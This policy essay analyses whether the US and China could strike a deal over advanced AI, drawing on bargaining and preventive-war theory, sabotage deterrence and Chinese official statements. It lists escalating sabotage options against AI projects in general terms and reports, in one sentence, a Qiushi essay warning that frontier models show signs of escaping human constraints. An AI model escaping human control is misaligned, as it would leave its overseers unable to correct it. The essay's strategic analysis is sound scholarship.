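The payment works only if the two sides agree about where *p* is heading. Suppose the leader is sure that *p* will be 0.9 next year, and the rival is equally sure that it will be 0.7. By waiting, the leader expects to get 6,989 units and the rival 4,692. Together they expect nearly 11,700, so no division of the 10,000 units available today will satisfy both. They would settle now only if waiting a year reduced the prize's value to them by more than about 14%.

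Simsek and Yildiz (2014), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, study this kind of optimism. In their example, Ann and Bob are dividing a dollar, and each expects to hold three quarters of the bargaining power later. If a dollar then is worth more than about 67 cents today, each values waiting at more than half a dollar today, so they don't settle. They settle once their bargaining power stops changing, because neither can then hope for a better position. As evidence, Simsek and Yildiz cite a finding that between 1947 and 1990 the US Congress passed 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after one. Campaigning also takes up legislators' time, so optimism may account for only part of the difference.

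If the lead in an AI race compounds, bargaining power may keep changing until one side has won. Optimistic governments would then agree to a deal only when little surplus was left.

In *Waiting to Persuade*, Yildiz (2004) finds that long delays arise when optimistic bargainers also expect to learn as they go, because each then waits for events to persuade the other. Optimism alone does not cause such delays, and bargainers who learn slowly enough settle at once. But patient bargainers can delay for a very long time, and in *Bargaining with Optimism*, Yildiz (2011) adds that both may know from the start that the delay will bring losses. AI developers provide new evidence every few weeks. In 2026 the rankings seemed to favour China in July and the United States by December, so either government could reasonably think that a few more months would prove it right.

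Secrets make such disagreements harder to settle. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives the example of Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought Russia would almost certainly win a war. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia made no real concessions because it thought Japan would not dare to fight. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had told them this, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

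A government with a powerful unreleased AI model would face a similar problem, because it could not easily prove its strength without showing the rival what to copy or defend against. The trend may also be hard to foresee. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's theory to conflict between people and AI systems, and notes that steady increases in data and computing power can produce sudden jumps in ability. If those jumps surprise even the developers, two governments are unlikely to agree about them in advance.

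### What each side would have to accept

Even if the two governments agreed on the forecast, the rival might reject the resulting terms. If both thought the leader had a 95% chance of winning, an equal split of the surplus would leave the rival with 1,846 units. China's leaders would have to give up more than four fifths of the total because of a forecast, at a time when their models trail by about seven months and their nuclear forces are intact.

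The concessions could also weaken the rival further. Fearon cites the 1939 war between Finland and the Soviet Union. Stalin wanted a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, largely because it feared he would use them to press for more. A rival that agreed to stop training its most advanced models would face a similar risk. It would fall further behind by keeping its side of the deal, and the leader could then demand new terms.

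Much of the surplus in Forethought's model comes from both sides' dislike of risk. If the leader didn't mind risk, it would value an 80% chance of 10,000 units at 8,000. The surplus at *p* = 0.8 would then drop from 8,409 to about 1,990, and an equal split would leave the rival with only about 1,000 units. If neither side minded risk, there would be a surplus only if the race itself was harmful, which it usually would be. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that if fighting is destructive, even two states that enjoy gambling could do better by agreeing to draw lots with the same odds. For example, if racing carried a 10% chance of a catastrophe that destroyed the whole prize, two states that didn't mind risk would have about 1,000 units to share by not racing.

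A leader might also care more about staying ahead than about how much it has. Suppose it cares only about how many times richer it is than its rival, again on a logarithmic scale. At *p* = 0.8, it would refuse any deal that left it less than about 250 times as rich as its rival, so the rival could get at most 40 units out of 10,000. If both sides cared only about this ratio, one side's gain would be the other's loss, so no deal could benefit both.

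Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, defines the problem of relative gains more narrowly, as a state's fear that the other side will later use its gains for threats or extortion. He finds only slim evidence of that fear in two studies of trade disputes, where the states may have been bargaining for a larger share. A state with this fear might sign a deal if its partner could bind itself not to use its gains that way. Such a promise would not persuade a leading state that valued supremacy for its own sake, but it could ease part of Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's concern, which is about what an authoritarian government would do with AI.

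### A promise that the leader would later want to break

Suppose the two sides agree on the forecast and on a split of 6,150 to 3,850, and the leader then wins. To honor the deal, it must leave the rival 3,850 units that it could take. Both sides can foresee this when they sign, so the rival has little reason to make concessions for a share it doesn't expect to receive. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it and can't prove that it will keep its word.

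No court can make a great power keep its word the way courts enforce domestic contracts. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, a rising state would like to guarantee that it won't exploit its future position, and the declining state would like to accept. But both know that the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state dominates.

An invented example illustrates Fearon's simple model of the problem. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year, and each values next year's benefit at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. If they fight, each loses 0.5 once, and the winner takes the entire benefit from then on. The leader has a 60% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance in any later year.

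If the two states fight this year, the leader can expect 5.5 and the rival 3.5. Permanently dividing the benefit 60–40 would give them 6 and 4, so both prefer that to war. But if the rival waits until next year to fight, it can expect only 0.5. The leader could then demand 95% of the benefit every year, and the rival would do no better by resisting. Even if the leader gave up the entire benefit this year to compensate, the rival would get only 1.45 in total, well below the 3.5 it can expect from fighting now. The 60–40 deal therefore fails even though neither state is mistaken about anything.

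This distrust can arise without bad intentions. In Fearon's model, each state understands the other's motives perfectly, and the rival fears "the peace it will have to accept" more than it fears an attack. Powell finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war and works out how fast power must shift before bargaining breaks down. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence and describes commitment problems as especially dangerous.

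The commitment problem also weakens premise 2. Greater future strength lets the leader ask for more, but it makes the leader's promises worth less to the rival today.

Some leaders would be less tempted than others to break the deal. On Forethought's logarithmic scale, moving from 6,150 units to 10,000 is worth only about a twentieth as much as moving from 1 to 10,000. A leader who valued outcomes this way would keep the deal if breaking it carried more than about a 5% chance of ending up with a single unit, while a leader who didn't mind risk would break it unless that chance was above 38%. So a cautious leader might well keep its word if the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, but a leader with a decisive strategic advantage would face hardly any such risk.

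Forethought recognises that the winner would have a strong reason to break the deal. It suggests several ways to enforce it, including AI systems that police the terms, and leans towards thinking some combination could work. But these methods would be untested when the two governments had to rely on them, and officials might find them too strange to trust.

### Why an enforceable deal can still take a long time

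If the two sides solved the commitment problem, they might bargain harder. Theorists of international cooperation used to argue that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because either can punish cheating later. Fearon agreed in a 1998 article that a long future makes a deal easier to enforce, but he argued that it also gives each state more to gain by holding out for better terms, since both will live with them for longer.

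In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then have to enforce it. Bargaining is a war of attrition, in which each refuses to concede in the hope that the other will give in first. Let *x* be the leader's yearly share under the deal it prefers and *y* its share under the other deal. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be what each side loses every year without a deal, and *r* the rate at which both discount the future. If they don't settle immediately, the average delay in years is

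(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

In one of Fearon's examples, *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and each side loses 5 a year by going without a deal. With a 10% discount rate, the average delay is one year, and the two sides have about a 63% chance of settling within a year. With a 2% discount rate, the average delay rises to five years and the chance of settling in the first year falls to 18%. Because the two sides care more about the future, they spend longer without an agreement that both want.

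A deal over AI could be unusually long-lasting. Forethought envisions one that permanently divides the resources that advanced technology makes available, including those in space. On Fearon's account, such lasting stakes would give each side a powerful reason to hold out for better terms. States tend to settle short-term matters, such as a joint effort to stabilize a currency, much faster, which is one argument for an agreement that expires. Fearon also shows that if neither side knows how much the other loses by waiting, the side that loses less holds out longer and is more likely to get its way.

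This result depends partly on there being only two possible deals. If the sides can propose any division and each knows how much delay would hurt the other, standard bargaining models predict that they will agree immediately. Long delays can return when this information is private, because a state shows that it can withstand delay by holding out. The United States and China could divide money or computing power in many ways, but they would have fewer ways to settle who controls the most advanced model.

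### Unwilling leaders and unbelieved ones

A leading state may make no offer because it prefers to wait, or because it knows its rival wouldn't believe one. In both cases, outsiders see a leading state that has not offered serious terms. In Fearon's model, states that expect every deal to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously. He predicts that they will discuss how to monitor an agreement, sign vague statements for political purposes, or not bargain at all.

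The AI talks between Washington and Beijing in late 2026 produced general principles and plans to discuss testing, which fits that prediction. But a leader that only wanted to keep its advantage might agree to the same things, and Trump had said he did not want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

Fearon offers a way to tell whether leaders are unable or unwilling to make a deal. Leaders who believe they are losing a valuable agreement only because they can't enforce it should be unhappy about that and looking for a solution. By this test, the American government of the 1950s looks mostly unwilling. It said that arms control was unsafe without inspections, but Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supported the 1955 "Open Skies" proposal for aerial inspection mainly to deflect allied and public pressure for arms control. In a memo that June, he wrote that the Soviet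 economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished".

Historians can read that memo in two ways. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred an unrestrained arms race to any agreement they could conceivably reach with Moscow, which would mean no offer was ever coming. Fearon thinks Dulles and President Eisenhower wanted a settlement eventually but expected the Soviet Union to give way first. In that case, the United States would have made an offer once waiting became too great a burden.

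Disbelief was also part of the problem. Soviet leaders rejected inspectors because they didn't trust American assurances that the inspectors would not spy. Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that a mouse in a room with cheese will go for the cheese. In the 1960s satellites let each side count the other's missiles without sending inspectors, and serious talks on limiting missiles followed. The main disputes were about which missiles to count and who would back down. This suggests that weak monitoring had been a real obstacle and that hard bargaining then took its place.

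A leader that doesn't want a deal can also pretend that its objection is about enforcement, as Nixon and Kissinger did when they demanded on-site inspections in 1970. Its response to an offer of workable verification is therefore better evidence of whether it wants a deal than its complaints that no workable method exists.

An unwilling leader might change its mind if delay became more harmful to it or if the rival offered more now, like the extra 361 units in the example above. A bigger concession doesn't help a leader whose promises the rival doubts, because the rival would be giving up more for a promise it still doesn't believe. Such a leader has to limit what it could do later. Fearon points out that a rising state can even gain by giving away part of its new strength, much as expanding European powers sometimes let others make compensating gains. In 1914 Russia might have wanted to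 promise Austria-Hungary that it would not push too hard in the Balkans once it was stronger, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing".

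## How a rival reads being told to wait

People who want the United States to win the AI race before it negotiates have published their plans, so officials in Beijing can read them. Those officials can also read the American government's AI Action Plan of 2025, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese strategist who reads these statements alongside Aschenbrenner's essay learns that the United States will offer terms once China has lost. The strategist would then ask what an American government would want to do at that point.

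### What the promise is worth to the side that waits

An invented example shows how a rival might discount the leader's promise. Suppose everything at stake is worth 100, and the leader promises that after winning it will offer the rival a deal worth 30. If the leader makes no offer or breaks its word, the defeated rival gets 2. The rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader will ever make the offer, because a leader that has already won has less need of a deal, and a 50% chance that later governments will honor the offer if it comes. The rival therefore expects a 25% chance of getting 30 and a 75% chance of getting 2, which makes losing the race worth 9 to it.

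A losing rival would get that 9 however hard it had raced. If it has a 20% chance of winning, and winning is worth 90, racing is worth about 25, compared with 9 for standing aside. So an offer the loser gets regardless makes defeat less frightening but gives the rival no reason to slow down.

The leader could instead promise to make the offer only if the rival holds back. A rival that raced and lost would then get 2, which lowers the value of racing to about 20. Holding back is better only if the rival thinks it has at least a 63% chance of actually getting the offer. Amodei's version has an advantage here because his coalition would start sharing benefits early, so a country could see how it treated its first members before deciding whether to join.

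Because of the commitment problem that Powell describes, the rival will also trust the promise less if it expects a larger shift in power.

### Insincere, unable to bind its successors, or running out the clock

A rival could read the promise in at least three ways, and each calls for different evidence.

On the most hostile reading, the leader never means to make the offer and talks about it only to keep the rival quiet or to reassure its own public. This reading would become more likely if the leader kept raising its definition of "decisively ahead" or turned down a workable method of verification. It would also become more likely if the leader showed little interest in what the deal is supposed to achieve, since a government that doesn't much want its rival's restraint won't concede much to get it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* argues that Aschenbrenner assumes an American government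 that cares about an international safety regime, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control.

Washington's chip export policy is evidence against the hostile reading. It has repeatedly loosened its controls and let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government set on permanent supremacy would be unlikely to do. But the sales also earn money for an American company, so they don't show that Washington is ready to share its lead in any other way.

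A more charitable rival might accept that today's leaders mean what they say but doubt that their successors will feel bound by it. American AI policy gives it good reason to. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The Biden administration had tried to contain China by restricting its access to chips, while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks argued that China's AI systems should run on American chips. The change on chips helped China, but it also showed how quickly a new president can drop the last one's policy. Delaney adds that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests, and he expects China to distrust any assurance that it would respect Chinese sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage. A rival that holds this view will want whatever it can get now, in a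 form that a later president can't take back.

A rival could also believe that it will lose its bargaining power while it waits for the promise to be kept. American intentions would then hardly matter, because each year of waiting would leave the rival with less to offer, withhold or threaten. The rival would have evidence for this if the American lead widened year after year, American data centers became harder to reach, and the United States made progress towards missile defenses that could stop a retaliatory strike. So far the evidence is mixed. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months without a clear trend, but if progress is speeding up, a seven-month lag is a larger gap in capability than it used to be.

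The countdown is the most dangerous of these readings, because a rival that believes its leverage will expire has a reason to use it soon, even against a leader it trusts. A rival that thinks the offer is a sham but expects to catch up can ignore it.

### The rival's options

Waiting is the easiest option, and it makes sense if the lead is temporary. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might let the Americans win the race to AGI and follow quickly, believing it would be better at using the technology. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could effectively control an AGI built by a private American laboratory. In that case they would have a strong interest in spying on American research instead of stopping it.

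This strategy depends on copying. Delaney thinks China may never need to do anything drastic if AI develops slowly, or if China can still steal the weights of the best models well into an intelligence explosion. But running a stolen model takes chips, and with far fewer chips than the United States, China might get much less work out of the same AI.

A rival that expects copying to fail could speed up its own program. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* warns that China, which does not appear to be racing towards superintelligence now, may feel compelled to start if it believes the United States is racing. Such beliefs can form on thin evidence. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to compete. One official later concluded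 that this was a sales pitch. Chinese companies have as much reason as American ones to ask their government for money to match a foreign threat.

The rival could also build leverage that doesn't depend on having the best AI. Fearon, in the same collection, lists ways for a nuclear state to keep its deterrent credible against a more advanced opponent. It could build hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, keep missile submarines in large lakes where enemy forces hunting them can't go, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country in advance. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defenses. Such measures might preserve the rival's ability to refuse the leader's terms, but several would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

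The rival could also settle early on poor terms. If it believes time is running out, it should prefer a bad deal now to a worse one later, and an advocate of winning first might hope for this. But if the leader says it will offer terms only after it has won, it rules out the one response that would have suited both sides, and the rival must choose among the others.

The remaining responses are sabotage and attack, which Delaney orders by severity. The mildest is a cyberattack on a data center or on the training of a new model. Covert acts come next, such as hiring American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, followed by the assassination of leading researchers, missile strikes on data centers, and tactical nuclear strikes. The most severe is a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would destroy electronics across much of the country. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely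 than the one before.

### When conflict looks better than waiting

Powell worked out how fast power must shift before a state chooses a destructive conflict over a peaceful division. Even the weaker state can make that choice if its relative power is falling, as it is for a rival facing a compounding lead.

The reasoning starts from what the leader will be able to take by force next year. From then on, the leader won't accept less than that, and no promise it makes today can change this. The most the rival can expect from peace is therefore whatever would remain. If the rival could secure more than that by forcing a conflict this year, it does better to fight. Powell (2006) expresses this as a condition on how much the leader's strength grows, which in simple form is

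δM′ − M > B − (M + N)

where B is the value of everything the two sides have to divide, M is what the leader could secure through conflict this year, and M′ is what it could secure next year. N is what the rival could secure through conflict this year, and δ is how much a benefit next year is worth compared with the same benefit now. The left-hand side is the improvement in the leader's position, which comes at the rival's expense. The right-hand side is what conflict would destroy, and so what peace is worth to the two sides together.

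In the earlier example of two states dividing a yearly benefit, the leader's chance of winning a war rose from 60% to 90% in a single year. There, B was 10, M was 5.5, M′ was 8.5, N was 3.5 and δ was 0.9. The left-hand side is 2.15 and the right-hand side is 1, so the rival fights. If the leader's chance had risen only from 60% to 70%, M′ would have been 6.5, the left-hand side would have been 0.35, and the leader could have offered the rival enough to avoid war.

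Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, finds that studies of revolutions, civil wars, international conflict and high public debt share a mechanism in which large, rapid changes in relative power lead people to make wasteful choices. When power shifts slowly, the side that is gaining can compensate the other a little at a time.

A compounding lead turns a slow shift into a rapid one, as in the growth example from the section on timing, where the leader starts with 55.6% of the two countries' combined output and approaches 100% in year 20. Suppose the rival could force a showdown in any year and fix the division of a prize at that year's shares, minus the damage the showdown does. Discounting makes little difference over one year, so we can ignore it. Under the condition, the rival should then force a showdown when the leader's share is about to grow by more percentage points in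 a year than the percentage of the prize the showdown would destroy.

| Year | Leader's share | Leader's share a year later | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.6% | 55.8% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 60.0% | 60.9% | 0.9 |
| 11 | 60.9% | 61.9% | 1.0 |
| 15 | 66.7% | 69.2% | 2.6 |
| 18 | 77.8% | 85.7% | 7.9 |
| 19 | 85.7% | nears 100% | 14.3 |

The less of the prize interfering would destroy, the earlier a compounding lead gives the rival a reason to do it. If a showdown would destroy 20% of the prize, as a war between nuclear powers easily could, the yearly shift never reaches the threshold and peace lasts throughout. If it would destroy 6%, the rival prefers to act in year 18. If covert sabotage could freeze the balance while destroying only about 1%, the rival has a reason to act in year 11, when the leader is only about one and a half times its size.

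These dates are probably too late for a rival that looks several years ahead. If it expects the two sides to fight in year 18 anyway, it would rather fight earlier, while it is stronger, unless the leader can pay it enough each year to wait. The dates may be too early for a rival that isn't sure the lead is compounding, since the first ten years look much the same either way. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) notes that economic shifts large and rapid enough to provoke a preventive war are "exceedingly rare". An intelligence explosion would be an exception, so the historical record can't show how states would respond to one.

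### Whether the threat of sabotage would stop a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to act on this logic. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the effort. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and could go as far as strikes on data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this threat will keep the peace by deterring any state from making the bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and that the great powers are already in this situation. If they are right, the plan to win first fails before the leader has to decide whether to offer a deal, because the rival won't let it win.

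*Superintelligence Strategy* argues by analogy, with no model or data to support it. It also came out at an awkward time, in March 2025. That January, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, its co-author Wang had run a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which had military contracts. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder which of the two messages to believe.

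*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examines a similar arrangement, in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects and so keep capabilities low. It argues that this can be stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can damage it. Governments could strengthen both conditions. The paper cites as precedents the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of German nuclear research in the Second World War, and American cyber operations against North Korea's program. These cases show that states do sabotage dangerous projects, but none of the targets was a nuclear power as strong as its attacker, so they are weaker evidence of what the United States and China would risk against each other.

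Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't believable. He says neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A government would have no obvious threshold for when to strike, and its intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could also block any later attack, which gives each side a reason to race ahead in secret. The doctrine would therefore deter little, while each side watched the other, constantly afraid that it had missed the decisive moment.

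Much of Mazarr's case depends on AI progress being gradual. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and its practical use. In Powell's terms, each yearly shift in power would stay small enough for both sides to accept. Mazarr concedes that this could change if a single clear threshold appeared. So he and *Superintelligence Strategy* disagree more about whether a sudden shift in power is coming than about how states would respond to one.

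#### Delaney's three premises

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) breaks the argument for sabotage into premises and puts a probability on each:

- China expects near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- Given that belief, China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- Given that action, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

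Multiplying these three estimates gives a chance of about 25% that threats or acts of sabotage will delay AI development by at least six months. The estimates are one analyst's judgment, and the result is sensitive to them. It would be 51% if all three were 80%, and about 13% if all three were 50%.

On the first premise, Delaney expects China to follow American research closely through espionage. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and they could be caught by surprise. On the second, he thinks the lack of clear red lines is a serious weakness, because the United States could enlarge its data centers and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step justified an attack. But he adds that an ambiguous threat can still deter, as when NATO countries don't say exactly which Russian incursion would lead them to shoot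 down an aircraft. China could also start with small cyberattacks, which would show Washington where China's limits were and leave time to negotiate.

Delaney observes that someone who wanted sabotage to work as a deterrent might put data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and keep their cybersecurity below the highest level so that rivals could see inside. A leading state that believes in its lead is unlikely to do either. If it intends to win first, it will harden its data centers, and the rival may take this as a sign that time is running out.

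#### Lower estimates from RAND

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, rate the danger much lower. They set aside whether AGI is technically possible and ask what would follow politically if progress towards it continued. They identify variables that make preventive war more or less tempting, then work through three scenarios that could lead to an attack. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, though it seems higher for a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than for one trying to prevent it.

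Burdette and Demelash are judging the chance of war, whereas Delaney's 25% covers any interference that causes six months of delay, including cyberattacks short of war. A reader could accept both and expect a good deal of sabotage but very little fighting.

The finding about monopolies matters more for a rival that has been told to wait. If the state that already has AGI is the more likely attacker, because it wants to keep others from getting it, waiting doesn't make the rival safe. The rival could let the leader win, start to catch up a few years later, and be attacked for it. Aschenbrenner's guarantee of non-interference is meant to rule this out, but it would have to hold when the leader was most tempted to break it.

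#### The Perry World House and RAND essays

In September 2025, RAND and Perry World House published a collection of five essays by experts who disagree. The collection has no joint finding, and none of the essays tests a model or collects new data.

Fearon gives the strongest reason not to attack. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it has more at stake. If AGI leaves this unchanged, the first country to build it gains limited power to coerce the other, and neither has good reason to race at all costs or to strike first. On Fearon's account, a rival with a secure arsenal never quite faces a deadline for attacking, because it can always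 refuse demands that threaten its survival. AGI could still help a state seize less vital territory, and Fearon mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a possible case.

Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders may not see it Fearon's way. The AI race would cause a war only if it gave some government a motive to attack and deterrence then failed. Both depend on what leaders believe AGI will do, and they may believe it long before it is true. Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack under protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance or reward. Protection has gaps because a defender has to cover laboratories, power lines, software and people, while an attacker can choose whichever is weakest. Retaliation requires knowing who was responsible, which is hard to establish after a cyberattack or a quiet act of sabotage. Threatening to destroy the attacker's AI in return may not deter a state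 that is already losing the race, since it would give up an inferior program to stop a superior one.

The other essays disagree about speed. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when each side must guess what the other has, and she argues that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects speed to make companies and governments neglect safety. He also warns that a state that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail would feel pressure to strike first. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a group of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Kreps and Brundage would both have reason to object to a plan to win first and offer terms later, since it would combine speed with secrecy about the leader's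 best systems.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* takes a position between the optimists and the pessimists. It argues that China or the United States would be unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But it notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and suggests that a state might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is where a crisis over something else could most easily turn into one over AI.

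An open attack on American data centers therefore looks unlikely while the lead is modest and nuclear deterrence holds. Covert sabotage is much more plausible, because it costs little and is hard to trace. Chinese leaders' disbelief in superintelligence has helped keep the risk down, but the risk grows as they start to take the idea seriously.

### What people in China have said

Chinese government plans from 2025 and 2026 describe AI mainly as a tool for the economy. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's article of May 2026. It aims to spread AI through industry, raise growth and ease the problems of an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. In the state newspaper *People's Daily*, the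 National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

Officials who think of AI this way have little reason to take American talk of dominance as a sign that they are running out of time, since a country that gets electricity a few months late doesn't lose its independence. Mazarr likewise reports that Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think wide use of AI and freely available models matter as much as having the most capable system.

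Public plans are an imperfect guide to what leaders think in private, and the evidence comes from a small group of people. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* relies heavily on Ó hÉigeartaigh for its view that China isn't racing. Both the article and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* argue that American companies have exaggerated the race for their own benefit. The practical evidence supports them to some extent. Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would probably require, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* finds none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

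Chinese companies and scientists are more divided than the official plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though they have much less money than their American competitors. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI, which he thinks must be able to interact with the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, also thinks true AGI needs a body. If they are right, the United States is ahead in the wrong technology. The entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng, who argues that the gap could become a lasting difference in research speed, comes closer to the countdown reading.

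The clearest reaction to American talk of dominance came from an unnamed Chinese participant at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. Washington released its Action Plan during the conference. According to Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America who was there, the participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. This is one secondhand remark, and it doesn't represent the Chinese state. But it suggests how a win-first plan could harm its own prospects, since anyone in Beijing who proposes restraint has to explain why China should hold back while the Americans say they intend to win.

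Official language became more alarmed in late 2026. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. One essay, even in *Qiushi*, does not establish what Xi Jinping believes. But someone who expects an intelligence explosion is closer to believing that an American lead could compound. That person also has a reason to want an agreement, because an AI that escaped human control would threaten China whichever country built it.

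### Whether a larger lead makes Beijing readier to talk

Anthropic claims that engagement with China has the best prospects when the United States is far ahead. This claim rests partly on the assumption that the Chinese government will seek a deal if it sees itself falling behind.

Events in 2026 don't clearly support this. Beijing agreed to a dialogue on AI in September, after a summer in which Chinese models had seemed to be catching up. An advocate of a large lead could answer that what mattered was the American advantage in chips, which was overwhelming throughout. The dialogue is also a poor test, because neither side gave up anything important to get it.

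Delaney gives a better argument that fear could lead Beijing to negotiate, as the advocates hope. He expects that a China frightened enough to sabotage American AI would also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. But his bargain is a mutual slowdown before either side has won, and it works because the United States stops trying to widen its lead. A leader that waits until it has won to offer terms creates the same fear without offering a bargain to relieve it.

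Fear of a growing American lead gives Beijing a stronger reason to negotiate, but equally a stronger reason to spend more, steal more or interfere with American data centers. Its choice depends a good deal on whether it thinks it can get a deal while it still has something to trade. If Washington says it can't, Beijing's visible worry, which is the advocates' best evidence that pressure is working, could just as well be a sign that Beijing is preparing to act.

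## What a fixed date could change

A fixed date for the offer would give the rival something to wait for and end the leader's yearly choice between offering and waiting. Whether the rival would believe the date is a separate problem. If it does, the effect depends on exactly what the leader has promised to do by then.

In the earlier example of a rival deciding whether to hold back, racing was worth about 20 to the rival if the leader would reward only restraint. A rival certain of an offer worth 30 would hold back. But if it was certain only of some offer, and the leader could keep its promise with terms worth 2, it would race.

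### Four promises a leader could date

The least a leader can promise is to open talks by a certain date. It gives up little more than the freedom to refuse a meeting. The rival learns something about what the leader wants, and the rival's officials who favor restraint have a reason to ask for patience. Washington and Beijing made such a promise in September 2026, when they agreed that their AI dialogue would meet by November. A leader can make the promise meaningless by filling the agenda with minor matters or letting the talks drag on. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date". Because the treaty sets no deadline, states without nuclear weapons have complained about slow progress ever since but have been unable to point to a date that anyone missed.

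A promise to make an offer goes further, because the leader has to write down its terms. Its allies, its legislature and the rival can then see what it would settle for. The rival gets a chance to accept before its position worsens, and can publish the terms if they are unreasonable. But the leader can still choose terms it expects the rival to refuse, as Nixon and Kissinger did in 1970 over missiles with multiple warheads.

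The leader could instead promise to hand over or share something specific, such as computing time, access to a model or medicines developed with AI. The leader would give up a real asset, and the rival would get something useful even if later talks failed. But the asset could lose its value before delivery. Suppose that in December 2026 the United States promised to give China its best current model in December 2028. If China stayed seven months behind, it would have an equivalent of its own by July 2027, 17 months before the delivery. A share of whatever computing power the leader had on the delivery date would hold its value better, though the leader would then have a reason to undercount its chips.

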